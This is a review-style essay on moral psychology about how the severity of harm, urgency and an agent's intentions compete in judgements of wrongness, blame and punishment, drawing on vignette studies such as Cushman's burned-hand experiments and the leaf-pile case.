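# How harm severity and urgency compete with judgements of the agent in moral evaluation

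## What is being judged, and what it means for severity to outweigh the agent

Moral evaluation means judging acts, and the people who commit them, as right or wrong, excusable or blameworthy. When an act has hurt someone, a judge can consider what happened and what the situation demanded, as well as what the person responsible intended, what they knew and what they are like. Psychologists study how people combine these considerations, mostly by asking them about short written stories, while philosophers and lawyers argue over how people ought to combine them. Many people think, perhaps correctly, that a bad enough result or a pressing enough emergency counts for more than anything about the person. But "counts for more" can mean several things, and evidence for one of them is often no evidence for the others.

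Suppose a driver goes through a red light and knocks a cyclist down. The cyclist might bruise a knee or die, and the difference could be due to luck alone. The driver might have missed the light because of low sun or a text message, or might have recognised the cyclist and hit them on purpose. The driver might also have been rushing a badly bleeding passenger to hospital. Each of these details would change many people's opinion of the driver or the act, though not always in the same direction.

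The result of an act can by itself add years to a prison sentence. Cushman (2008), in *Crime and punishment*, describes two men who drive home drunk from the same bar in Massachusetts. One hits a tree and can expect a $250 fine, while the other kills a girl and faces two and a half to fifteen years in prison. Philosophers call it moral luck when people judge someone differently because of results outside that person's control. Psychologists use the narrower term outcome effect for a difference in moral judgement between two cases that differ only in what resulted.

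### Four questions about one accident

Someone who judges the driver may be answering any of four questions: how bad the act was (wrongness), whether it was allowed (permissibility), how much fault the driver bears (blame), and what penalty the driver deserves (punishment). The answer to one can change without the others changing. For example, a person can coherently hold that going through the light was equally wrong whether or not the cyclist died, and that the driver who killed someone should still get the longer sentence.

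Cushman used vignettes (short stories whose details an experimenter changes one at a time) to test whether people separate the questions. In one, Jenny, a sculpture student, is welding metal that her partner holds. She either wants to burn her partner's hand or does not, and either believes the heat will reach it or does not. The partner either gets burned or happens to let go in time. That gives eight versions of the story, and Cushman wrote eight such stories. A different group of participants answered each of the four questions (a between-subjects design). Cushman then calculated how much of the variation in the average ratings each detail explained.

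| Judgement | What participants rated, from 1 to 7 | Belief | Desire | Harm occurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness | How wrong the behaviour was | 62% | 21% | 3% |
| Permissibility | Whether the behaviour was permissible or forbidden | 63% | 21% | 3% |
| Blame | How much blame the agent deserves | 50% | 13% | 22% |
| Punishment | How much the agent should be punished | 38% | 30% | 20% |

So the burned hand hardly affects judgements of wrongness or permissibility, but it considerably affects judgements of blame and punishment. Even for blame and punishment, belief and desire together explain about three times as much as the harm does. These figures can show only a limited amount about severity, because Cushman compared a burn with no burn. For the driver, that would be like comparing a collision with a near miss, rather than a bruise with a death. Nobes et al. (2023) note that researchers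 in this area typically cross two levels of intention with two levels of outcome. *Parsing the Behavioral and Brain Mechanisms of Third-Party Punishment* (Nußberger, Montgomery and colleagues, 2017) points out that both vary by degree in real life.

*Moral Judgments*, Malle's (2021) review of the field, suggests that questions about permissibility, wrongness, blame and punishment may get different answers because they have different objects. People usually ask whether something is permissible before anyone has done it, and they call an act wrong when someone has done it on purpose. Blame is directed at a person, for accidents as well as deliberate acts, so it has to take account of what happened and whether the person could have prevented it. Malle treats punishment as a sanction based on moral judgement more than as a further kind of judgement. It is also awkward to measure, since participants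 asked "how much" punishment to give may be thinking of anything from a fine to jail.

"Permissible" and "wrong" are not simple opposites either. Malle describes an experiment about a runaway train that someone can switch onto a track where it will kill fewer people. When asked whether switching was permissible, 65% of participants said yes. If the two words were opposites, we would expect 35% of a separate group to call switching wrong, but 49% did.

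The separation looks weaker in some other data. In *Wrongness and Blame Judgments and Their Dynamics*, Gaboriaud, Gautheron and colleagues (2024) used a within-subjects design, in which each participant sees several versions and can compare them. The same 144 students judged wrongness in some stories and blame in others. On a scale from 0 to 6, a harmful outcome added 0.83 points to blame and 0.73 to wrongness, a gap too small to distinguish from chance. Malle warns that people who get both questions in such designs may blur them into one. But *punishment* and wrongness do seem to stay separate. Experiments in *The behavioral and neural basis of empathic blame* found that outcomes affected punishment more than wrongness, even when the same participants gave both ratings. It seems safest to keep all four judgements separate and to be cautious about claims that lump blame with punishment.

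### What belongs to the agent

Agent assessment is whatever a judge concludes about the person or system that caused the harm. The review *Moral judgment as information processing* describes an early and influential list of these conclusions by the psychologist Shaver: whether the agent caused the event, foresaw bad consequences, intended it, acted freely, and understood that the act was wrong. A driver who aims at a cyclist meets all five conditions, while a driver who hits the cyclist because he was dazzled by the sun may meet only the first.

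The driver reading a text message is a difficult case because nobody would say the driver meant to hit anyone. Judges instead blame such a person for negligence, the failure to take the care or notice the risk that a reasonable person would. Malle asks whether the agent could have prevented the harm, by foreseeing it or by physically doing something else, and whether the agent should have done so. When both answers are yes, people may blame the agent quite heavily for a pure accident.

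Character matters too, and so does the kind of agent, since a judge may hold a person and a machine to different standards. A character cue can change how people see the rest of the event. *Why Motive Matters* describes an experiment in which participants read about a driver who caused an accident while speeding home to hide either an anniversary gift or cocaine. Although the hidden object had no physical effect on the crash, participants blamed the cocaine driver more, and were more likely to pick that driver out as its main cause.

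### Harm caused, harm averted and three kinds of urgency

The hospital version of the story involves two kinds of harm. The cyclist's injury is harm caused, and the worse it is, the harsher the judgement usually becomes. The passenger's death is harm averted, meaning harm that the act prevents or is meant to prevent, and judgement usually becomes milder the more likely and serious that harm is. The legal paper *Affirmative Action in Criminal Justice* uses almost the same example. The balance of reasons may favour driving that would ordinarily be reckless if the danger to the passenger matches or exceeds the danger to everyone else on the road. Malle gives a more everyday example, in which a father hurts his daughter by pulling sea urchin spines out of her foot to prevent an infection.

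The claim that "severity mattered more than intention" is therefore incomplete until someone specifies whose harm is in question. The harm a driver means to avert also depends partly on what the driver believes. If the passenger turns out to have had a dramatic but harmless nosebleed, the driver averted nothing but may still have had excellent grounds for trying.

"Urgency" can also mean different things. The threat in the story may be imminent, as when the bleeding passenger will die within half an hour. The agent may have little time to decide, as when a child steps into the road and the driver has a second to brake or swerve. Or an experimenter may have put a time limit on the person judging. Any of these can occur without the others. The driver with the bleeding passenger may have had several minutes to think of calling an ambulance, and someone may have one minute to decide whether to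 board the last bus out of a town that will flood next week.

An imminent threat strengthens the case for the act itself when there is no safer way to meet it. *Affirmative Action in Criminal Justice* treats duress this way, holding that someone coerced by a threat of immediate death has a good reason to comply because the harm is close and there is no other way out. Lack of time to decide matters more to the judgement of the agent, since it limits what the driver could have foreseen or done. Time pressure on the judge changes neither the act nor the agent, and it may have the opposite effect. In *Mental states*, a review of when intentions and beliefs matter to moral judgement, Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues (2026) report that hurried or distracted people fall back on visible outcomes. That could make them harsher towards an accident, but it doesn't show whether they would excuse an act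 done in an emergency. The term situational urgency covers the imminent threat and the agent's lack of time or choice, but not the judge's hurry.

### Three senses of "outweigh"

Severity might outweigh the agent by having the larger weight in the final judgement; call this dominance. It might instead shrink the weight that people give to intention, so that once the cyclist is dead it matters less whether the driver meant it; call this discounting. Or the context might change the verdict while the judge's view of the agent stays where it was, which is an override. A simple formula expresses dominance and discounting:

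J = a + b(intention) + c(outcome) + d(intention × outcome)

J is the judgement, for example blame on a scale from 0 to 10. Let intention be 0 for an accident and 1 for a deliberate collision, and let outcome be 0 for a bruise and 1 for a death. Then *a* is the blame for an accidental bruise, *b* is what intention adds when the result is a bruise, and *c* is what a death adds when the collision was an accident. The last term, *d*, applies only when a deliberate collision causes a death. It is the difference between the blame in that case and the sum of *a*, *b* and *c*, and researchers call it an interaction.

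Here is an invented example, with a = 1, b = 5, c = 3 and d = −2.

| Invented blame ratings | Bruise | Death |
|---|---|---|
| Accident | 1 | 4 |
| Deliberate | 6 | 7 |

Intention adds five points when the cyclist has a bruise and only three when the cyclist dies, so there is discounting, but there is no dominance because *b* is larger than *c*. With *b* = 2, *c* = 5 and *d* = 0, there is dominance but no discounting, because the death adds more than the intention does and intention adds two points in either case.

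Studies tend to report *b* and *c* as standardised weights, meaning the number of standard deviations (a measure of spread) the judgement moves when a factor moves by one standard deviation. In *Which Matters More*, Li, Xiao and Sun (2025) asked 623 people to rate the intention, the outcome and the blame in six stories as outsiders, and found a weight of 0.70 for intention and 0.26 for outcome. In a later experiment, participants who imagined being the victim gave outcome more weight (0.52) than intention (0.40). This second result is dominance, though the question changed along with the viewpoint: outsiders rated how far the agent *should* be blamed, and imagined victims rated whether they *would* blame the agent. The weights also depend on the range of the stories. If intentions ran from innocent mistakes to attempted murder but injuries only from a bruise to a sprain, intention would almost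 automatically get the larger weight, even after standardising.

Li and colleagues also found something like discounting. Among outsiders judging harm from spoiled sushi or stray insecticide, the weight of intention fell from 0.53 for minor harm to 0.33 for severe harm, while the weight of the outcome ratings barely changed (0.35 and 0.38). For imagined victims, the fall from 0.41 to 0.35 was not statistically significant. Gaboriaud and colleagues, comparing harm with no harm, found hardly any discounting. Intention added an average of 2.46 points on their 0-to-6 scale, outcome added 0.78, and the interaction was −0.14.

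A negative *d* is easy to over-interpret. The arithmetic is symmetrical, so the invented table could equally describe people who care less about the death once they know the collision was deliberate. A negative *d* can also appear because ratings of deliberate killings are already near the top of the scale and can't rise much further. Interactions can also be positive. *Inferences about moral character moderate the impact of consequences* (Siegel, Crockett and Dolan, 2017) found that consequences had a larger effect on people's judgements when they inferred a bad character.

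A deeper difficulty is that *c* may contain some assessment of the agent. People who learn that the cyclist died may conclude that the driver must have been careless, and blame the driver for that. This is mediation, an effect that works through a third factor. In the invented example, a death adds three points to the blame for an accident. If it added only one point among participants who thought the driver equally careless, the other two would have come from judging the driver more careless, and it would be misleading to credit them to severity alone. According to Kupfer and colleagues' summary, Kneer and Machery's *No luck for moral luck* found that severe harm made agents seem more negligent and also raised penalties directly. Psychologists disagree about how much of the outcome effect is direct and how much works through judgements of the agent.

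The formula has no term for override. One could add a term for harm averted, with a negative weight, but a lower J would not show that the judge's view of the driver had stayed the same. Learning about the bleeding passenger may well improve that view, much as learning about the cocaine worsened it. *Dissolving the Puzzle of Resultant Moral Luck* sets out a philosophical account on which justifications generally work this way, by showing that the agent had more regard for other people than it first appeared. If that is right, a pure override may be rare. It is still possible, since Kupfer and colleagues describe participants who thought it right to kill one person to save others but still thought badly of the character of someone who *wanted* to do the killing. Researchers could detect this only because they asked about the act and the person separately.

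## Psychological models of how outcomes enter moral judgement

People tend to blame a careless driver more when the cyclist they hit dies than when the cyclist is unhurt. Psychologists mostly agree that this happens, but they disagree about why. The death might increase blame directly, by upsetting the person judging, or by making the driver seem more careless. If it only makes the driver seem more careless, then severity affects blame by changing the assessment of the agent and does not compete with that assessment.

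### A direct effect

The Simple View, as Kneer and Machery call it, is that a worse outcome makes moral judgement harsher directly, without first changing what the judge thinks of the agent. It implies that if two judges agree about everything the driver wanted, knew and ought to have noticed, but only one believes the cyclist died, that judge will be harsher on the driver. The outcome's weight *c* in the formula for judgement should therefore stay the same size when researchers control for everything the judge thinks about the driver.

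If *c* fell to zero, the Simple View would be wrong, at least for that judgement. A nonzero *c* is weaker evidence in its favour, because researchers can only control for the opinions they have measured. In practice, the "direct effect" is whatever those opinions do not explain. Kneer and Machery acknowledge that the direct effect of outcomes on punishment in their own study might disappear if someone measured the right additional opinion.

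### Feeling first

According to defensive attribution, one of the oldest explanations, a serious accident threatens people's sense of control, and they restore it by deciding that someone could have prevented the accident. In a 1966 study by the psychologist Elaine Walster, people judged a man whose car had rolled down a hill, and they blamed him more when it injured two people than when it hit a tree stump. The theory predicts that severity affects blame more among people who can imagine the same thing happening to them than among people who are in no such danger. *A Theory of Blame* (Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe, 2014) reports that early results were hard to replicate and that researchers kept having to add conditions to the theory. A later meta-analysis found an average correlation of only 0.17 between severity and blame.

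Alicke (2000), in *Culpable Control and the Psychology of Blame*, interprets Walster's finding differently. In the story, the man might not have set the handbrake properly. Participants who disliked the outcome may have thought worse of how he handled the brake, and so blamed him more.

In his culpable control model, Alicke assumes that people know what blame is supposed to depend on: whether the agent acted freely and on purpose, whether the act caused the harm, and whether the agent wanted and foresaw it. But people also react emotionally, almost at once, to the harm, to everyone involved, and even to things that should be irrelevant, such as race. An unpleasant reaction makes them want to blame someone. They may then accept weaker evidence, read the same evidence as more damning, or look only for evidence that supports blame. Alicke calls this blame validation. Sometimes the feeling raises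 blame directly, and people adjust their view of the evidence afterwards to fit. In *What Is Blame and Why Do We Love It?*, Alicke, Rogers and Taylor (2018) hold that blame validation can overwhelm people's tendency to make allowances or forgive.

The distinctive prediction concerns how people treat evidence once they know the outcome. Mazzocco and Alicke tested it with a story in which four teenagers ask a subway passenger for money, and the passenger feels threatened and shoots one of them dead. The experimenters told some participants that the four belonged to a gang and had robbed people before, and others that they were top athletes raising money for their football team. There were four witness statements, two favouring the prosecution and two the defence, and participants could choose three to read. Of those told about the athletes, 75% chose more prosecution statements than defence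 statements, compared with 40% of those told about the gang.

Alicke also describes a story in which a homeowner shoots a presumed intruder, who is either a violent burglar or the daughter's boyfriend collecting clothes. When the victim was the boyfriend, participants blamed the homeowner more and thought that the homeowner's two beers and bad mood had played a larger part in the shooting. These ratings of the causes did not account for the extra blame, so Alicke concludes that participants blamed the homeowner first and adjusted the ratings afterwards.

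Malle and colleagues doubt that a wish to blame explains the homeowner results. Some versions of the experiment had a control group that learned nothing about the victim, and blame in the boyfriend version was typically no higher than in that group. The burglar version lowered blame, and a wish to blame can't explain leniency. The homeowner was also right about who was in the house in the burglar version and wrong in the boyfriend version, and a judge might reasonably ask whether the mistaken homeowner should have checked. Young, Nichols and Saxe found that people gave more blame to agents with false beliefs even when nothing bad had happened.

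These objections seem strong against the homeowner stories and weaker against the witness statements. Someone who honestly wondered whether the passenger should have known better would have as much reason to read the defence as the prosecution. The culpable control model would be hard to defend if people upset by a harm searched evenly for evidence on both sides and gave excuses their full weight. But Alicke expects little distortion when the evidence is clear and feelings are mild, as when someone causes harm during an epileptic seizure. A fair test therefore needs ambiguous facts and a harm that participants care about.

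### Asking questions in order

Malle and colleagues think people usually handle the evidence better than that. In their path model, a judge notices that an event has violated a norm, then asks whether a person caused it. If a falling branch knocked the cyclist down, the judge may be upset but has nobody to blame. If a driver did, the judge asks whether it was on purpose. For a deliberate collision, the judge considers the driver's reasons and whether they justify it. For an accident, the judge considers whether the driver should have prevented it and could have. People skip questions whose answers are obvious, and may go through the rest quickly and without noticing.

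The outcome can enter this sequence in two places. It helps determine which norm the driver violated, since killing someone violates a stricter norm than bumping into them. It can also be evidence on a later question, if a terrible accident suggests that the driver was paying very little attention.

Guglielmo and Malle tested this order by giving people bare reports of bad events and letting them ask whatever they liked. People mostly asked about causes, then about intention once they knew a person was involved, and then about reasons once they knew the act was deliberate. When the experimenters offered information instead, people were quickest to accept the kind that comes next in the model, even when they had only two seconds to decide. The pattern was less clear for accidents, where people often asked about prevention but also about background details and whether anyone else was involved.

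Monroe and Malle tested how people revise their blame when they learn new facts. In one story Eric broke Monica's arm, which most people take to be an accident. After first rating his blame, participants were slower to revise their rating if they learned Eric's reasons, which imply that he did it deliberately, than if they learned whether he could have prevented it. They also lowered their blame for mitigating facts as readily as they raised it for aggravating ones, and their final ratings averaged the same as those of people who received all the facts at once. This fits poorly with Alicke's prediction that an excuse reduces blame more when people hear it early. For example, if a man crashed his car after his fiancée jilted him on the morning of their wedding, Alicke would expect people to blame him less if they heard about the jilting first.

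So people can revise blame fairly, but they may not do so for everyone. Kupfer and colleagues cite a later experiment by Monroe and Malle in which strong US partisans gave less weight to excuses when the wrongdoer was on the other side. *Cognitive Blame Is Socially Shaped*, a more recent statement of the path model, suggests that people might base blame on the evidence in ordinary life because blaming has downsides and communities expect people to justify it. Perhaps partisans feel less pressure to justify blaming an opponent.

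The path model would be wrong if people heavily blamed agents for accidents they agreed nobody could have prevented, or if they typically considered an agent's reasons before knowing whether the act was deliberate. Spellman argues in *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals* that people may go back and forth repeatedly between assigning blame, identifying causes and imagining what might have happened instead. If so, the model's fixed order may describe only the first pass.

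### A bad result as news about the risk

The path model allows outcomes to affect whether people think the driver took enough care, but it doesn't quantify the effect. Kneer and Machery tested a more specific route, in which a bad outcome makes people think the harm was more likely, so they see the agent as more negligent and judge the agent more harshly.

Suppose a driver glances at a phone while approaching a junction, and the judge does not know how dangerous that is. The chance of hitting someone might be 1% or 10%, and the judge thinks these equally likely. The expected risk is then 5.5%, halfway between them. Now imagine 200 such glances, 100 at safer junctions where the risk is 1% and 100 at dangerous ones where it is 10%. On average they cause 11 collisions, one at a safer junction and ten at dangerous ones. After a collision, the judge should therefore put the risk at:

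(10 × 10% + 1 × 1%) / 11 ≈ 9.2%

The other 189 glances end safely, 90 of them at dangerous junctions and 99 at safer ones. After a safe arrival, the judge should put the risk at:

(90 × 10% + 99 × 1%) / 189 ≈ 5.3%

So two judges can start with the same opinion, reason correctly, and still conclude that one driver took a risk about 1.7 times as large as the other's. Most of the change comes from the collision, because both judges already expected a safe arrival.

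This explains why a collision might bring more blame than a near miss, but it does not automatically explain why a death should bring more blame than a bruise. If one collision in ten is fatal at both kinds of junction, the estimate after a death is still 9.2%. A death raises the estimate further only if a larger share of collisions are fatal at dangerous junctions, perhaps because traffic moves faster there. If half the collisions were fatal at dangerous junctions and a tenth at safer ones, the estimate would be about 9.8% after a death and 8.6% after a bruise. This difference is quite small, so the probability route seems to explain the effect of harm better than the effect of its severity.

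The probability route predicts that the outcome effect will disappear among people who already know the exact risk, because they learn nothing more about it from a collision. It also predicts a change in what people think the driver *should* have known. On a rival account by Royzman and Kumar, people project their own knowledge of the result onto the driver, and so think that the driver *did* know. Kneer and Machery's experiments supported the probability route over this rival, though some of the effect on punishment remained unexplained.

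People may also raise their probability estimates too much after a bad outcome. Kneer and Machery suspect that much of the effect comes from hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how probable an event was once it has happened. A judge whose estimate rises from 5.5% to 40% after one collision has raised it far more than the arithmetic justifies. Even the 9.2% may be a poor basis for blame if the driver had no way of knowing it.

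On both this account and culpable control, people who learn of a death should rate the driver as more negligent. The accounts differ on whether the rating leads to the blame or the blame influences the rating, which is hard to settle by statistical analysis of answers that people gave after reading the whole story. Researchers could test this by asking about accidents for which nobody is responsible, such as a falling branch. If a bad result raised people's estimates of the risk just as much in those cases, there would be no need to assume a wish to blame.

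### Two processes, and why people punish accidents

Most of these models cannot easily explain Cushman's burned-hand experiments, in which harm affected judgements of blame and punishment but barely affected judgements of wrongness. If a bad result makes people angry with the agent, or convinces them that the agent was careless, the act ought to look more wrong as well. Kupfer and colleagues raise this objection to accounts in which the outcome makes people more inclined to condemn.

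Cushman proposes that people use two processes to make moral judgements. One starts from what the agent wanted and believed, and mainly determines whether people judge the act wrong. The other starts from the harm and works back to whoever caused it. People draw on both when they assign blame and punishment. They would therefore judge throwing a stone at a cyclist equally wrong whether it hits or misses. If a pedestrian trips and knocks the cyclist over, they would not judge the act wrong, but may still assign the pedestrian some blame.

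This model would fail if outcomes affected judgements of wrongness as much as punishment, or if judgements of blame followed the same pattern as judgements of wrongness. There is some evidence for both. Kneer and Machery cite an experiment by Gino, Moore and Bazerman in which outcomes affected ratings of how ethical an act was as much as they affected blame and punishment. In Kneer and Machery's own experiments, blame followed the same pattern as wrongness and only punishment differed, perhaps because they asked how "blameworthy" the agent was, whereas Cushman asked how much "blame" the agent deserved. Malle suggests that Cushman's pattern may arise because wrongness concerns the act and the intention behind it, while blame also covers the result. Ordinary English fits this suggestion, since it is natural to ask how much blame someone deserves for what happened, but a search of a billion-word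 collection of English found no example of "how wrong was what happened".

The separation between punishment and wrongness has held up better. In *To Punish or to Leave* (2015), Martin and Cushman argue that punishing accidents can teach people to take care. If someone keeps breaking a flatmate's glasses, the flatmate may never find out whether this is carelessness or bad luck, but charging the person for each glass gives them a reason to hold the next one more firmly. As Kupfer and colleagues summarise the argument, punishing outcomes alone can be enough to signal that harm will not be tolerated. This is especially useful when intentions are hard to establish and there is nobody else to live or work with.

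Such lessons only work on people who can change what they do. Martin and Cushman (2016) discuss the gunman Charles Whitman, whose attack left 13 people dead and 32 wounded. Whitman had written that he had recently begun having strangely violent thoughts, and an autopsy found a brain tumour. Martin and Cushman note that many earlier studies found people condemned agents less for the harm they caused if the agents lacked control over their behaviour. The second process therefore can't respond to the size of the harm alone. If people punished uncontrollable accidents as heavily as controllable ones, teaching would poorly explain why they punish accidents at all.

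### One careful driver

The models make different predictions about a driver who is clearly not at fault. Suppose the driver was sober and attentive, everyone knows that the risk at this spot was one in a thousand, and a cyclist shot out of a hidden driveway. In one version the car kills the cyclist, and in the other it just misses.

| Model | Does the death make judgement harsher? |
|---|---|
| Direct effect | Yes |
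| Defensive attribution | Yes, mainly among judges who fear the same accident |
| Culpable control | Perhaps a little, through feeling alone, since the evidence leaves little to distort |
| Path model | No, because the driver could not have prevented it |
| Probability route | No, because the death does not change the estimate of the risk |
| Two processes | Punishment and blame may rise, but wrongness should not |

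Few experimental stories settle the driver's care this completely. When participants can still wonder about it, the same results often fit several models.

### Judging the person

In their person-centred account, Uhlmann, Pizarro and Diermeier argue that people make moral judgements chiefly to work out what sort of person they are dealing with, so that they can predict how that person will behave elsewhere. People therefore use acts and outcomes as evidence about character. Kupfer and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants thought worse of a chief executive who asked for a marble table engraved with the executive's own likeness than of one who asked for a cash bonus, although they considered neither request wrong.

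Character may affect blame for accidents too. Malle and colleagues describe a study by Nadler and McDonnell about a man whose garden shed, full of oxygen tanks, explodes and kills a teenager. Although the explosion was the same each time, participants blamed him more if he was a football coach illegally giving oxygen to his players than if he delivered medical equipment for a living, and less if he kept the tanks for a daughter with a respiratory disease. But the reason for running a risk also bears on whether the act was justified, and American criminal law takes it into account, so the result does not show that people were judging character alone.

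On the person-centred account, an outcome should affect moral judgement only to the extent that it reveals the agent's character. A death might show that a driver is reckless, but it should make no difference if everyone can see that it was pure chance. It would therefore count against the account if outcomes changed people's judgements without changing their view of the agent's character. Malle reports that people draw only cautious conclusions about character, especially from unintentional harm. People also judge acts separately from character. In one study, they thought it more immoral to steal a dead chicken than to have sex with one, but thought the sex revealed more about the person's character. If people judged acts mainly by what they reveal about character, the two rankings should have agreed. The account may explain whom people trust better than it explains how much they blame someone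 for an accident.

### When it is worth finding out what someone was thinking

Kupfer and colleagues suggest that people use different methods in different situations. On their cost-benefit account, people look into someone's intentions and beliefs when they expect the benefits to outweigh the drawbacks. Finding out that a harm was accidental can save a useful friendship, but it takes effort, the conclusion may be mistaken, and making excuses for someone whom everyone else condemns can look disloyal. The severity of the harm influences both whether people investigate and how heavily they weigh what they find, as do the relationship, the level of threat, local norms and the audience. For example, if a boy kicks a ball through a window, his parent may want to know exactly how it happened, while a neighbour may only want to know who will pay for the damage.

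The account fits a fairly wide range of facts. Distracted people judge accidents more harshly even though they can still tell that the harm was accidental, which suggests that they give intention less weight. The law often doesn't require proof of intention for traffic and building-code offences, where the evidence would be expensive to gather and the fines are low.

Severity is harder to place because it can make intentions either less or more important. Legal liability for very dangerous activities, such as keeping tigers, tends to depend on results and precautions, not intentions. But when the accused faces a long prison sentence, the law is more likely to require proof of what they were thinking. A death on the road may increase both the need for deterrence and the length of the sentence. Unless someone has estimated the costs and benefits beforehand, the account could fit almost any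 result, so it doesn't predict whether a death should make people more or less interested in the driver's mind.

Ordinary vignettes are also a poor test, because participants usually learn what the agent intended without giving anything up. A better test would make them give up time or money to learn whether the driver saw the red light, and would vary whether they will have to work with the driver afterwards. On the cost-benefit account, participants should choose to find out more often when doing so takes little time or money and when they will need to rely on the driver. If they chose to find out equally often in every case, that would be good evidence against the account.

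## Experiments that change the outcome and keep the act the same

The simplest way to test whether outcomes affect moral judgement is to give two groups of people the same story with different endings. If the groups are large and randomly assigned, a clear difference between their average ratings must come from the ending. Participants who see only one version don't know that the experimenter is changing the outcome, so they can't adjust their answers to look consistent. But they also have nothing to compare the case with. One participant may give a driver 5 out of 10 for blame for hitting a fence and mean "quite a lot, for a fence", while another gives 5 for killing a cyclist and means something much harsher. The ratings then understate the effect of the outcome.

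### A small average effect

Walster, who ran the 1966 experiment with the car that rolled down a hill, began with the observation that people mostly sympathise with the victim of an accident. But if the accident is serious and they think about it for long enough, they start to suspect that the victim could have avoided it. They might think, for example, that a family whose house flooded should have built it further from the river. On this reasoning, people could hold the victim responsible as easily as the person who caused the harm.

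Later experiments gave mixed results. In Gleason and Harris's *Perceived freedom, accident severity and empathic value* (1976), 192 people read detailed accident stories and assigned more responsibility when the accident was severe. Shaver could not reproduce Walster's result. *Attribution of responsibility for a bad accident*, a master's thesis in which 180 people read about a man or a woman who had a mild or a severe accident, did not reproduce it either. In Moroi's *An Experimental Study of Defensive-Attribution Theory*, 153 students judged both the perpetrators and the victims of four traffic accidents. Severity increased the responsibility they assigned to perpetrators but not to victims, which fits poorly with Walster's reasoning because it began with victims.

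Much of this disagreement could be due to chance. Later meta-analyses of many such experiments, such as Robbennolt's in 2000, have found that people assign more responsibility for worse outcomes. But the average correlation of 0.17 mentioned earlier means that severity accounts for only about 3% of the variation in blame. If we picked one person at random from those who read about a severe accident and one from those who read about a mild accident, the first would give more blame about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if severity made no difference. An experiment with 180 people would fail to detect an effect of this size more than a third of the time. We should therefore expect a few failed replications even if Walster was right that severity matters.

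The effect is also small when the harm is much larger than a road accident. *To Blame is Human* (2022), a systematic review of research on large-scale crises, found a small positive relationship between severity and blame in most studies. The strength of the relationship varied with the type of crisis and with who was supposed to be at fault. It varied less with whether researchers asked about "blame" or used another term, such as "responsibility". Loose wording therefore probably isn't the main reason the average effect is small, at least for crises.

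### Two children in a leaf pile

Effects that are small on average can be very large in particular cases. Nobes and Martin (2021) describe one such case, from Martin and Cushman's work, in *They Should Have Known Better*. Cynthia is driving home with her two brothers when the younger one asks her to drive through an enormous pile of leaves at the side of the road. She does, and feels two bumps. In one version, the car has killed two children who were hiding in the leaves. In the other, the bumps were large sticks and the car is undamaged.

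Ninety-four percent of the participants who read that the children died thought Cynthia should be punished, and the average sentence was one to three years in prison. Eighty-five percent of those who read about the sticks assigned no punishment. Nobes and Martin repeated the comparison with new participants and got almost the same result. Thirty of the 40 people who read the fatal version gave Cynthia at least a year in jail, while 36 of the 42 who read about the sticks gave her no punishment.

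Nobes and Martin also tested versions that stated how careful Cynthia had been, for a total of 343 participants. Across all the versions, the children's deaths raised punishment by an average of 5.35 points on a scale from 0 to 10, but raised blame by only 0.94 points. Blame apparently rose largely because participants saw Cynthia as more negligent when the children died. The two scales are not strictly comparable, since points on the punishment scale stood for actual penalties such as a fine or some weeks in jail. Still, many people seem willing to send Cynthia to prison for an outcome that barely changed how much they blamed her.

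The leaf-pile experiment shows that the outcome can matter a great deal to punishment when the agent means no harm. It doesn't show that the outcome outweighs the agent, because Cynthia means no harm in either version, so we can't tell how much her intentions would have mattered. Participants who gave her two years for an accident might have given her forty for aiming at the children. In terms of the formula, the experiment gives a large *c* for punishment but no estimate of *b*, and we need both to say which matters more. Like Cushman's burned-hand stories, it also compares harm with no harm, so it can't show whether two deaths bring a longer sentence than one.

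In other stories the outcome affects blame and punishment about equally. Nobes et al. give the ratings from an experiment by Alicke and Davis about a shooting much like the homeowner's. When the victim was a burglar who had been to prison three times, participants gave the gunman an average of 3.61 out of 10 for blame and 2.53 for punishment. When the victim was an innocent family friend, the averages were 5.78 and 4.53. The size of an outcome effect in one story is a poor guide to its size in another, since the difference in blame here is more than twice as large as in Cynthia's case and the difference in punishment is less than half as large. The stories also differ in what makes the outcome worse. The gunman shoots a man in both versions, and the result is worse only because of who the man was.

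### Varying intention as well

To find out whether outcome counts for more than intention, researchers have to vary both. Li and colleagues wrote each of their six stories about harm in four versions: no harm, accidental harm, a failed attempt to harm, and a successful one. In one story, Sun Yao sprays insecticide. Depending on the version, Sun Yao believes a neighbour is out or at home, and the neighbour is unaffected or goes into toxic shock. Each participant read all six stories in just one version. Another 628 people read six stories about helping and rated how much the agent should be praised.

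Later experiments used two stories of each kind. They compared outsiders with people who imagined being the person harmed or helped, and then compared minor harms with severe ones and small benefits with large ones. The table gives the standardised weights of intention and outcome in all six experiments.

| Who judged, and what they read | Blame: intention | Blame: outcome | Praise: intention | Praise: outcome |
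|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders, six stories | 0.70 | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| Outsiders, two stories | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| Person affected, two stories | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.58 |
| Outsiders, minor result | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| Outsiders, severe result | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| Person affected, minor result | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| Person affected, severe result | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.13 | 0.57 |

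The top row is evidence that outcome does not dominate moral judgement, at least when outsiders assign blame. Across the six stories, the weight of intention ranged from 0.66 to 0.74, while the weight of outcome never exceeded 0.29.

These figures need some care because Li and colleagues calculated them from participants' own ratings of intention and outcome. Suppose a participant reads that Sun Yao thought the neighbour was out, but is so upset by the poisoning that they rate the spraying as partly intentional and blame Sun Yao heavily. The calculation would attribute some of that blame to intention, even though it came from the outcome. Because participants were randomly assigned to the four versions, comparing the average blame in each would avoid the problem. Cushman's burned-hand experiments did compare versions, and the agent's beliefs and desires again explained more of the blame than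 the harm did, so the ranking is probably right even if 0.70 is too high.

For praise, the order reversed, with outcome weighted slightly more than intention (0.51 versus 0.44), though the two were equal in a story about a necklace. Li and colleagues suggest that people check intentions more carefully before blaming because a false accusation can end a friendship or provoke retaliation, whereas undeserved praise does little damage. This is plausible, but none of their experiments varied how much harm a mistaken judgement would do.

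Outcome outweighed intention most clearly among the 296 people who imagined being the neighbour poisoned by Sun Yao or a colleague who ate bad sushi. This result is tentative, both because the question was worded differently and because the weights vary between similar experiments. Among outsiders judging the same two stories, the weight of intention fell from 0.69 in the first experiment to 0.58 in this one for the insecticide, and from 0.74 to 0.65 for the sushi. Those shifts of about 0.1 are nearly as large as outcome's lead of 0.12 among the imagined victims, so that lead is not very secure. The contrast between outsiders and imagined victims within this experiment is larger and harder to dismiss.

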